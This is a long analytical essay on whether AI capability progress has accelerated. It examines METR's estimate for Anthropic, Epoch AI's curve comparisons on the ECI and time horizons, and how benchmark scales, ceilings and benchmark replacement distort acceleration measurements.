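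Developers can measure this before they train a model to reason, so a new method of reasoning training would not directly explain the fall. A larger increase in compute might explain it, since METR's finding about training compute covers only Anthropic. The 7.1x is also on a different scale from AECI, so it does not mean that OpenAI is accelerating more than three times as much as Anthropic. It is useful evidence that something changed at a second company in early 2026, but it does not identify the cause.

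### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny, it removed material including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but conceded that the redactions make its work harder to check.

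METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. This guards against hidden dependence on secret data, but readers still cannot judge the data. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

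The redactions affect the two main conclusions unequally. Anyone can question the trend on the published AECI chart and still find some acceleration, as dprkay did, but almost nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR offered no decisive evidence on the cause. The figure is best treated as the opinion of informed evaluators with unusual access, which deserves more weight than an outsider's guess but much less than a measurement.

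### The 2x threshold in Anthropic's policy

The exact size of the ratio matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at 2x. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus, filed days before METR's assessment appeared, that it might imminently meet that threshold. Cotra infers from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it, and that AI must be speeding up researchers' work by roughly ten times. If that help compounds as models improve, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

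The benchmark data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the 2x threshold. 2x is well inside METR's interval, and the odds that the true ratio is higher are roughly even. When a threshold falls in the middle of an interval, a small change in the estimate can change the official answer even though the evidence has hardly changed. METR made this point about the indicator that implied 1.97x, and suggested that it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the acceleration as roughly 2x than as less than 2x.

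Whether METR's central estimates meet the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. Suppose the overall ratio is exactly 2x and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8x, which is less than the "AI-attributable 2×" that Anthropic referred to in September. Reaching that would take an overall ratio of 2.25x at the same 80% share. Under Cotra's description of the policy, an overall doubling is enough if AI plausibly explains it.

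The choice of baseline can also change the answer. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, whereas METR used Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledges that this period may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, a ratio of 1.9x on METR's baseline would be about 1.6x on the policy's.

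More data would narrow the estimate only slowly. If the true ratio were 1.9x, excluding 2x with 95% confidence would require a standard error of about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.33 now. The error in a slope shrinks with the 3/2 power of time, so the faster period would have to last about three and a half years instead of one, even if the earlier slope were known exactly and everyone agreed on how to convert scores into capability.

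## The view that a new training method changed the pace once

The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI could contribute little to research. The best models METR had measured by that spring succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. The pace can therefore double without feedback, and some researchers think the public record shows only one such change. They think companies found a new way to train models, capability began to rise faster, and the frontier has followed a straight line since.

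The evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is good, and the new training method probably explains much of that change. The record is less informative about later progress, because a moderate further acceleration would look much like a straight line.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2. The mathematics benchmarks range from competition problems to FrontierMath. In WeirdML V2, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

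Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group; the second line can start higher |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | Changes once, or never |
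| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The first fits used ECI data up to June 2024 and time-horizon data up to January 2024. The winner was the curve with the smallest average error over the six months after each cut-off.

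Epoch also checked whether the result depended on a single model. It removed one observation at a time and compared the curves again. If another curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch treated the two as about equally good. In a record of 20 models, one such trial is enough to meet that threshold. Epoch calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index combined. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one of the three measures, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

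Six months of data is too little to test the claim that the pace changed only once. In the reasoning split, progress is steady after the change, whereas in the quadratic or the exponential it keeps getting faster. Suppose capability is now rising by 14 points a year on two curves, but on one the pace stays there and on the other it increases by 4 points a year every year. After six months the curves would differ by half a point, which is less than half the usual scatter of record-setting releases around their trend. After two years they would differ by 8 points.

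WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch offers two explanations. The first is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on working under such restrictions. The second is that Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

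If the restrictions explain the result, it favours a training method over feedback as the cause of the 2024 acceleration. A method aimed at particular kinds of task should help most on those tasks, while generally faster research should help more widely. If the short record explains the result, it favours neither explanation. The result comes from one benchmark, so it deserves little weight either way.

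### Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models

Epoch AI later repeated the split for the ECI alone, with data up to 1 September 2026. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the day of that release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

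Reasoning training is a convincing explanation for the jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a non-reasoning model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, 25 days later. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used about 18% as much compute as training V3 did. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the two models differ mostly in the reasoning training. That training raised capability by about as much as a year of progress on the non-reasoning trend.

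Adopting a new method once should raise capability once, so a steeper slope needs more explanation than a jump. The usual explanation is that companies kept expanding the method. Reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase would nearly double the total. Growth from this source can therefore be very fast for a while, but then it has to slow down. If the frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year long after companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so easily, something else must be sustaining the pace, and help from AI would be an obvious candidate.

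The split also has an advantage over the alternatives that Epoch's prediction test does not remove. In the test, each curve is fitted without the scores of later models, but Epoch chose which curves to test and how to divide the models into two groups after seeing the whole record. It had already found the 2024 bend in an earlier analysis. Nobody in June 2024 could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, because no company had released a reasoning model.

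The reasoning and non-reasoning groups are largely separated by release date. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and 11 of the 13 models that determine the reasoning trend come from that later period. The grouping is not arbitrary, since the DeepSeek comparison is strong evidence that the method mattered. But the slope of 14 points a year measures the whole industry's progress since late 2024, including the effects of anything else that changed in 2025 and 2026.

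### Why the estimated break comes before its supposed cause

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the ECI and found that the best break date was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Ho and colleagues' bend of 1.95x falls in the same month. Epoch's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. METR's time horizon bends later, in October 2024, and grows 40% faster afterwards.

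Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the method. Epoch required the two halves of the bent line to meet at the break. If capability jumped in September, a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen earlier to reach the higher level. The two separate trends give a rough idea of how much earlier, since the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model existed. An estimated break in April is therefore quite compatible with a change that happened entirely in September. Epoch's interval does not account for this, because the resampled fits also required the two halves to meet.

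The time horizon had no comparable jump. In METR's original data, o1-preview managed tasks of about 22 minutes, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, managed about 30. Both estimates are very uncertain, but without a jump, a bent-line fit should give roughly the right date for the change. The fitted date of October is close to o1-preview's release in September.

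There is also some evidence that the pace picked up before September. The best non-reasoning models barely improved between March 2023 and February 2024, then gained about 11 points in the following year, which the average of 6 points a year doesn't show. GPT-4's score is so uncertain that the first year may have been less flat than it looks. But a good part of the later rise came from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and reasoning models cannot account for that part of the rise.

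Epoch AI concedes that "reasoning" is a loose label. Within a few months, companies were using more compute to answer each question, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. Some of this could have begun before o1. The record supports a change in how companies trained and ran models during 2024 as the cause better than it supports any particular month or product. The early date does not support the feedback hypothesis, since AI systems were even less useful to researchers in April than in September.

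### Whether a second acceleration had begun by 2026

The question came up again when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. But outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly on the existing trend.

Todd considered four explanations. The first is that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI. The second is that Anthropic made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model. The third is that AI might be acquiring general skills that make ever longer tasks manageable. The fourth is that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that the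 company could progress three times as fast. Todd found the first two most plausible but could not exclude the others.

The productivity gains seemed too small to explain a tripling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research put the true figure at around 1.6x. Todd calculates that a 1.6x gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.2x. Anthropic reckons that even a fourfold gain would speed it up by less than 2x.

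A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the two indices did not really disagree. The figure of 161 came from converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so both results rested on the same data but made different comparisons. Mythos was far ahead of earlier Anthropic models and about where the industry as a whole was expected to be.

That difference fits the best argument for this view, which is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's break in late 2025 was a later instance of the one OpenAI had in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such change that year. OpenAI also made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list. If feedback had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should by now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its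 pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance, so nostalgebraist sees little reason to explain Anthropic's differently.

The timing is a problem for this argument. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only about 5 points. It then rose by nearly 16 points in a little over eight months, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The faster growth therefore began well after the initial jump. Nostalgebraist's explanation requires Anthropic to have been slow to expand its reinforcement learning. That may be true, but no public figures show when the expansion happened. The comparison with OpenAI makes METR's 1.9x much weaker evidence of feedback, but it doesn't establish another explanation.

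Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases also came out above trend on the ECI. They did, but only slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch's line in April and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it in June, while the usual scatter is about 1.2 points. By mid-August the line had risen 2 points past the standing record. Epoch fitted the line partly to these same models, so they look a little closer to it than they would to a forecast, but these results show no sign of an industry-wide doubling in the first half of 2026.

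Epoch's data stop before the GPT-6 models and Claude Fable 5.2. A record-setting model released in early November 2026 would have to score about 168 to stay on the line. Epoch's 90% prediction interval runs from about 164 to 174.

### How much a straight line can rule out

That interval extends 5 points above the old line. If the industry's pace had risen to 1.3x at the start of 2026, a record-setting model in June would have been about 2 points above the line, which is within the interval. If the pace had doubled, the model would have been about 6 points above, which is outside it. The steady line is therefore reasonable evidence against an industry-wide doubling in January, but almost no evidence against a rise to 1.3x.

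By early 2026, the time horizon was even less informative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months, so the model could have been well ahead of the trend or well behind it.

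A flat pace is also compatible with a working feedback loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also argues that the record shows no sign of acceleration. Taken literally, that conflicts with the 2024 change in pace, but it fairly describes the industry's ECI trend since then.

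These two claims are easy to reconcile, as a simple model shows. In the model, each point of capability gained from other sources speeds up research enough to bring r more points, those bring r² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r) points, and the process sustains itself only if r reaches 1. If Naam's estimate means that r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback adds 11% to 25% to progress. Nobody could see an acceleration of that size in the ECI, so its absence from the chart is hardly evidence for the estimate. Naam's case depends on the separate calculation of how strong the loop is.

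Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace, because progress gets harder. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes related work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each further unit of it costs more. If growing difficulty would have cut the pace by 20%, and AI made research 1.25 times as productive, the line would stay straight. A straight line can therefore rule out feedback-driven acceleration of a given size, but AI may still be contributing to the pace.

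The doubling in 2024 may be narrower than it appears. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in those areas. Progress may have been different on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This shows that models are still weak at such work, but a single round of tests cannot show whether they are improving faster than before.

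Data from inside the companies point to a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses ECI scores to project that the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that no model could have completed. A constant proportional gap would not affect the acceleration ratio, because it would lower the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the steady benchmark trend will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful for research, which is what matters for feedback.

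## The view that benchmark scales cannot measure acceleration

Every acceleration ratio depends on the assumption that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Some critics think no AI benchmark justifies this assumption. In their view, scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so nobody can say whether the latest improvement was larger than the one before it.

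The objection is mathematically correct. It weakens claims of gradual acceleration, the kind that feedback would probably produce, much more than it weakens claims of a sudden change of pace.

### Order and intervals

Finishing positions in a race give only an order. The runner in second place may be one second or ten minutes behind the winner, and the list of positions looks the same. A thermometer gives intervals as well as order, because a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 70°C to 80°C.

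Detecting acceleration requires comparing the sizes of successive improvements. Suppose three record-setting models appear a year apart with capabilities C₁, C₂ and C₃. Progress has accelerated if C₃ − C₂ is larger than C₂ − C₁, which cannot be determined just from knowing that each model is better than the last.

### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

The ECI gets its intervals from its S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each count as 10 points of capability. If Epoch had instead used a straight line that is as steep as the curve is at its midpoint and stops at 0% and 100%, the same rises would count as about 9, 6 and 3 points.

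The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. This second assumption matters more, because if each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. One could then replace every capability C with e^C and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every model kept its predicted score. The new index would fit the data equally well but have different intervals between models.

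The redrawn curves are not even strange. Writing K for e^C and L for e^D, the ECI's equation becomes:

score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

This is the Hill equation, which pharmacologists use to relate the dose of a drug to its effect. It has two constants per benchmark, like the original. METR's fit has the same form, with K as the model's time horizon and L as the length of the task. If C rises by the same amount every year, K multiplies by the same factor every year. No benchmark score can show whether C or K is the real measure of capability.

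The shared shape also lets the index separate changes in models from changes in benchmarks. Suppose the pace of progress doubles just as researchers start building benchmarks that cover twice the range of difficulty. In one year the best score on an old benchmark rises from 50% to 88%, and in the next year the best score on a new one rises from 12% to 50%. Both gains are 38 percentage points, but if the old benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and the new one has a slope of 0.1, the first gain corresponds to 10 points of capability and the second to 20.

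Epoch can estimate the new slope from models that took both tests. If one model scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one, and a slightly weaker model scored 80% and 9%, the S-shaped curve implies that the new slope is about half the old one, which reveals the acceleration. But those scores come from the bottom of the new benchmark, so applying the estimate to the middle relies on the assumed shape of the curve. If the new benchmark has fewer very easy questions than the curve implies, scores will climb quickly from the floor, the estimated slope will be too steep, and a real acceleration can look like a straight line. If it has more, the estimated slope will be too shallow, and steady progress can look like acceleration.

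### The same progress on two scales

Ho and colleagues published a formula for converting their capability scores into time horizons. They fitted it to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies this formula to a straight line that rises by 0.55 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The value in year 3 is their estimate for GPT-5.

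| Year | Capability | Gain in capability | Time horizon | Gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 25 seconds | |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 3.1 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.55 | 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 23 hours | 20 hours |

The same models have an acceleration ratio from one year to the next of 1x in units of capability and 7.6x in minutes.

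Minutes may be the better guide to economic value, because they have a true zero and employers pay for work by the hour. But when a quantity doubles steadily, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. At one doubling every four months, progress measured in minutes would be as large in the latest four months as in all the earlier history of computing. Most people find that absurd, which is a reason to use the logarithm, but this reason rests on an intuition about what progress means rather than on a measurement.

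Price does not even rank the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, by their difficulty for AI, though money might seem a more neutral yardstick. METR (2026) points to OpenAI's results on the benchmark, which showed no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded.

### What a change of scale can hide

A change of scale can't hide everything. Let g be any smooth function that converts capability C to a new scale and preserves the order of models. The pace on the new scale is:

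pace on the new scale = g′(C) × pace on the old scale

Here g′(C) is the factor by which the new scale stretches the old one at capability C. Capability is practically the same just before and just after a break date, so g′(C) is too, and it cancels out of the ratio. If the pace suddenly doubles on one scale, it doubles on every such scale at that moment. For example, if capability is 2.0 and its pace jumps from 0.35 to 0.70 units a year, the time horizon's growth jumps from 21 to 42 minutes a year.

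Changing the scale can remove gradual acceleration from a record. Suppose someone scores each level of capability by the date the best model first reached it. The frontier then advances by exactly one year per year, and any gradual acceleration disappears. This scale would be useless in practice because it assumes steady progress from the start. But it shows that the order of the models can't establish gradual acceleration without a separate reason to trust the intervals between scores.

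The protection for sudden breaks is also weaker in practice, because analysts must average the pace over long periods on either side of a break. Suppose the pace climbs smoothly from 6 points a year to about 20 over four years. The best-fitting line with one bend in the middle has slopes of about 8 and 15 points a year, close to what Epoch found for the ECI. This line stays within about 1.3 points of the curve, and record-setting releases scatter by nearly that much, so a bent line that fits well doesn't prove that the change was sudden.

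The rule about breaks also requires g to be smooth. If the scale has a kink, perhaps where one group of benchmarks replaces another, steady progress will appear to change pace there.

Comparing companies can help identify such a kink, because a flaw at one level of the scale should affect every company that passes that level. Anthropic's trend steepened in autumn 2025, when its best model scored about 147 on the ECI. The industry's best models had already passed that level by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and their trend did not bend. A flaw in the scale is therefore an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, although the company may still have improved most on the skills that benchmarks test.

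### Whether the choice of curve matters in practice

Ho and colleagues tried replacing their S-shaped curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. The two fitted about equally well. R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve explains) was 0.864 for the S-shaped curve and 0.868 for the clipped line, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

This is reassuring for ranking models or predicting their scores, but less so for measuring acceleration, because the data do not support one set of intervals over the other. A rise from 88% to 95% represents more than three times as large a gain in capability on the S-shaped curve as on a clipped line with the same slope in the middle. Both versions also apply one shape to all benchmarks, so comparing them does not test whether a single shape suits every benchmark.

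Another defence is that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, but that is too low to settle the question. The argument is that ranks contain no information about intervals, so the overall picture seems not to depend much on the intervals. Yet a line whose slope triples halfway along also has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, so two scales could agree that closely even if one showed a threefold acceleration and the other showed none. Ranks are also flawed because they rise faster whenever companies release more models.

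A more direct test would be to refit the index with several different curves and measure the 2024 acceleration each time. Ho and colleagues compared only how well the curves fitted, not the acceleration that each one implied. Two related tests would address changes in the benchmarks:

- Score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.

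If the acceleration disappeared under another reasonable curve, that would be strong evidence that it came from the scale, whereas its survival would be weaker evidence that it was real, since all the curves might share the same mistaken assumption. Using only older benchmarks would leave fewer tests hard enough for the newest models, so the estimates could become too noisy to detect a real acceleration.

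METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x for Anthropic came partly from varying the curve, so it gives a fair idea of how much the objection matters. Reasonable changes to the scale can reduce a large acceleration to a small one, but they do not easily remove it.

### Why agreement between measures may not help

Epoch AI notes that the ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated in 2024 and describes the two results as consistent. Their agreement would be good evidence of acceleration if the measures were independent. Suppose three measures each had a 30% chance of showing a false acceleration. If they were independent, all three would do so only about 3% of the time. If the same flaw caused the false acceleration in all three, they would do so 30% of the time, and the second and third measures would add no evidence.

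The real measures have a lot in common. They test many of the same models, mostly on software, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can mark. Companies train their models to do well on such tasks, and researchers design new benchmarks to separate the latest models.

A change in the mix of benchmarks can by itself make an index appear to accelerate. Suppose models improve at steady rates of 16 points a year on multi-step reasoning and 8 points a year on everything else. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the index, the index rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to three quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 1.4x.

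Something like this may have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. The ECI's estimated slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average for benchmarks released since then. The steeper slopes could mean that the new tests are especially good at separating reasoning models, but they could also mean that the tests cover a narrower range of difficulty. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, has a shallow slope, which weakly supports the first explanation.

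Even if the mix of skills the index measures did change, the acceleration might still be real. As models improve, people may want them to do tasks that depend more on reasoning. An index that gives reasoning more weight could then be tracking what matters for those tasks, even though its later points measure something different from its earlier ones.

The agreement is also loose. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon were smooth conversions of the same underlying capability, a sudden break should appear on both at the same date and with the same ratio. Epoch's estimates are 1.85x in April 2024 for the ECI and 1.4x in October 2024 for the time horizon. The uncertainty in these estimates is large enough to explain the difference, but it also means that two measures can easily appear to agree.

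### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

Critics also doubt that benchmark scores show how useful a model is for real work. Naam compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with internal company figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

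Naam finds that the projected horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the projection of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 raises these ratios to 133 and 177, which imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios for matched models are fairer. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

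The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures for how often AI agents completed research tasks without help. These figures allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table are estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
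| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so a very short 80% horizon is plausible, but the estimate comes from extending a curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The estimated 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is not far from the pace on benchmarks. The 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly may therefore hold only for work that requires high reliability, and not for work where success half the time is enough.

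Tasks that no model could complete would have a similar effect. If more than a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible because the instructions were unclear or the agent lacked access to a file, no model could reach 80% success. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that the improvement could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better models.

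Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR says its task lengths are best understood as the time someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, would need, but OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. If a newcomer would take five times as long as they do, that alone would reduce the gap from 33x to about 7x.

Models' time horizons normally differ widely between kinds of task. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Yet METR found similar exponential trends across the fields it studied. A benchmark can therefore greatly overstate what a model can do at work and still give roughly the right rate of improvement.

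Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours does not mean a model can do 26.7 hours of a researcher's work. It provides little evidence about acceleration, because detecting acceleration requires comparing the recent pace with the pace before AI contributed much to research. OpenAI's success rates begin in March 2026, when its researchers were already delegating work to AI agents.

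## What score ceilings and benchmark replacement do to the evidence

The four views differ first over how much information remains once models near a benchmark's ceiling and researchers replace it with a harder one. Evidence of a recent acceleration has to come from the newest models, which have the most scores near a ceiling and the most on unfamiliar tests. The remaining information is enough to estimate the average pace over several years, but a change of pace within the past year is much harder to measure because the errors are mainly in the newest releases.

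### What a point is worth near the ceiling

Running the ECI's equation backwards turns a score on one benchmark into a capability. If p is the score as a fraction, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, then:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

An error of one percentage point in the score shifts the estimate by about 0.01/(α·p(1 − p)). The table uses a slope of α = 1, the value Ho and colleagues assign to WinoGrande, and converts each shift into time at their pace of 0.55 units a year. The last column shows how many questions at a score of 50% would be as informative as 200 questions at the score shown, counting only random variation in individual answers.

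| Score | Shift from a one-point error | Equivalent progress | Value of 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 units | 0.9 months | 200 |
| 80% | 0.06 units | 1.4 months | 128 |
| 90% | 0.11 units | 2.4 months | 72 |
| 95% | 0.21 units | 4.6 months | 38 |
| 99% | 1.0 units | 22 months | 8 |

These figures are pessimistic because WinoGrande has a gentle slope. ARC-AGI's slope is about five times as steep, so a one-point error at 99% on that benchmark equals about four months of progress instead of 22.

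When capability is estimated from a single benchmark, errors near the ceiling skew the estimate upwards. At 99%, one unlucky point lowers the estimate by 0.7 units, but one lucky point produces a perfect score and an infinite estimate. A combined index largely avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues' fit minimises the errors in the scores themselves, so a saturated benchmark has almost no influence on a model's estimate, which depends instead on the tests the model has not yet mastered. The fit also includes a mild penalty on extreme values, which probably pulls the estimate for a poorly measured new model towards those of older models and would slightly hide an acceleration.

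### Wrong answers in the official key

If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% will place a model that scores 95% ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 units, above the benchmark's difficulty, again with a slope of 1. The correct ceiling gives ln(0.95/0.02), or 3.9 units. At a score of 50%, the same mistake changes the estimate by only 0.06 units, so nearly all the error is in the estimates for the strongest models.

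If a benchmark's true ceiling is below 100%, an analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% can mistake steady progress for a slowdown. Suppose the true ceiling is 97%, and capability starts level with the benchmark's difficulty and rises by 1 logit a year. The analyst will measure yearly gains of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 logits. If the pace instead doubles after the second year, the analyst will measure a third-year gain of 1.23 logits, which is only 1.4 times the gain measured for the second year.

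Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks have high error rates, but their equation sets every ceiling at 100%. Errors left in the answer keys therefore hide acceleration. Setting the ceiling too low can make progress appear to accelerate when it doesn't. If the analyst sets the ceiling at 96% when it is really 97%, the estimate for a model that scored 95% is 0.7 units too high.

### How one joining error affects every later model

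A harder benchmark restores the lost precision, but researchers first have to place it on the same scale as the old one, using models tested on both. The estimate for every later model tested only on the new benchmark depends on that placement.

Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year and researchers overestimate the new test's difficulty by 3 points. At the start of the year, the best model takes the old test and receives a correct score of 140. At the end of the year, the best model takes the new test and scores 155 instead of 152. The measured gain is 15 points, so progress appears to have accelerated by a factor of 1.25. The following year's measured gain is 12 points again, because the scores at the start and end of that year contain the same error. Averaged over the two years, the apparent acceleration falls to a factor of about 1.13.

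If the error is in the opposite direction, a year in which progress speeds up from 12 points to 15 will look like another 12-point year.

Ordinary confidence intervals can miss this problem because they treat the errors in different models' scores as independent. A single joining error may put all ten releases after the hand-over above the old trend, making them look like ten separate pieces of evidence. If researchers replaced the test every year and each joining error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio of one year's gain to the previous year's would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 from these errors alone.

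The ECI is less fragile than this example because dozens of benchmarks overlap and independent errors partly cancel. Ho and colleagues also exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so each remaining model links at least four, and their results barely change when they vary that rule. But their method gives double weight to a benchmark that is split into two similar halves. A new family of tests published in several versions could therefore skew the index towards whichever models do well on it, and the direction of that bias is unknown.

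### Why new benchmarks can look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve, where small errors matter as much as they do at the top.

Suppose a new test has a slope of 0.1, and the model linking it to older tests has a capability of 120. If the model scores 5%, the test's estimated difficulty is 149. A software fault that lowers the score to 2% raises the estimate to 159, while a lucky three-point gain, to 8%, lowers it to 144. The first error raises the difficulty estimate by about 9.5 and the second lowers it by only 5, so if both are equally likely, the estimate is too high on average.

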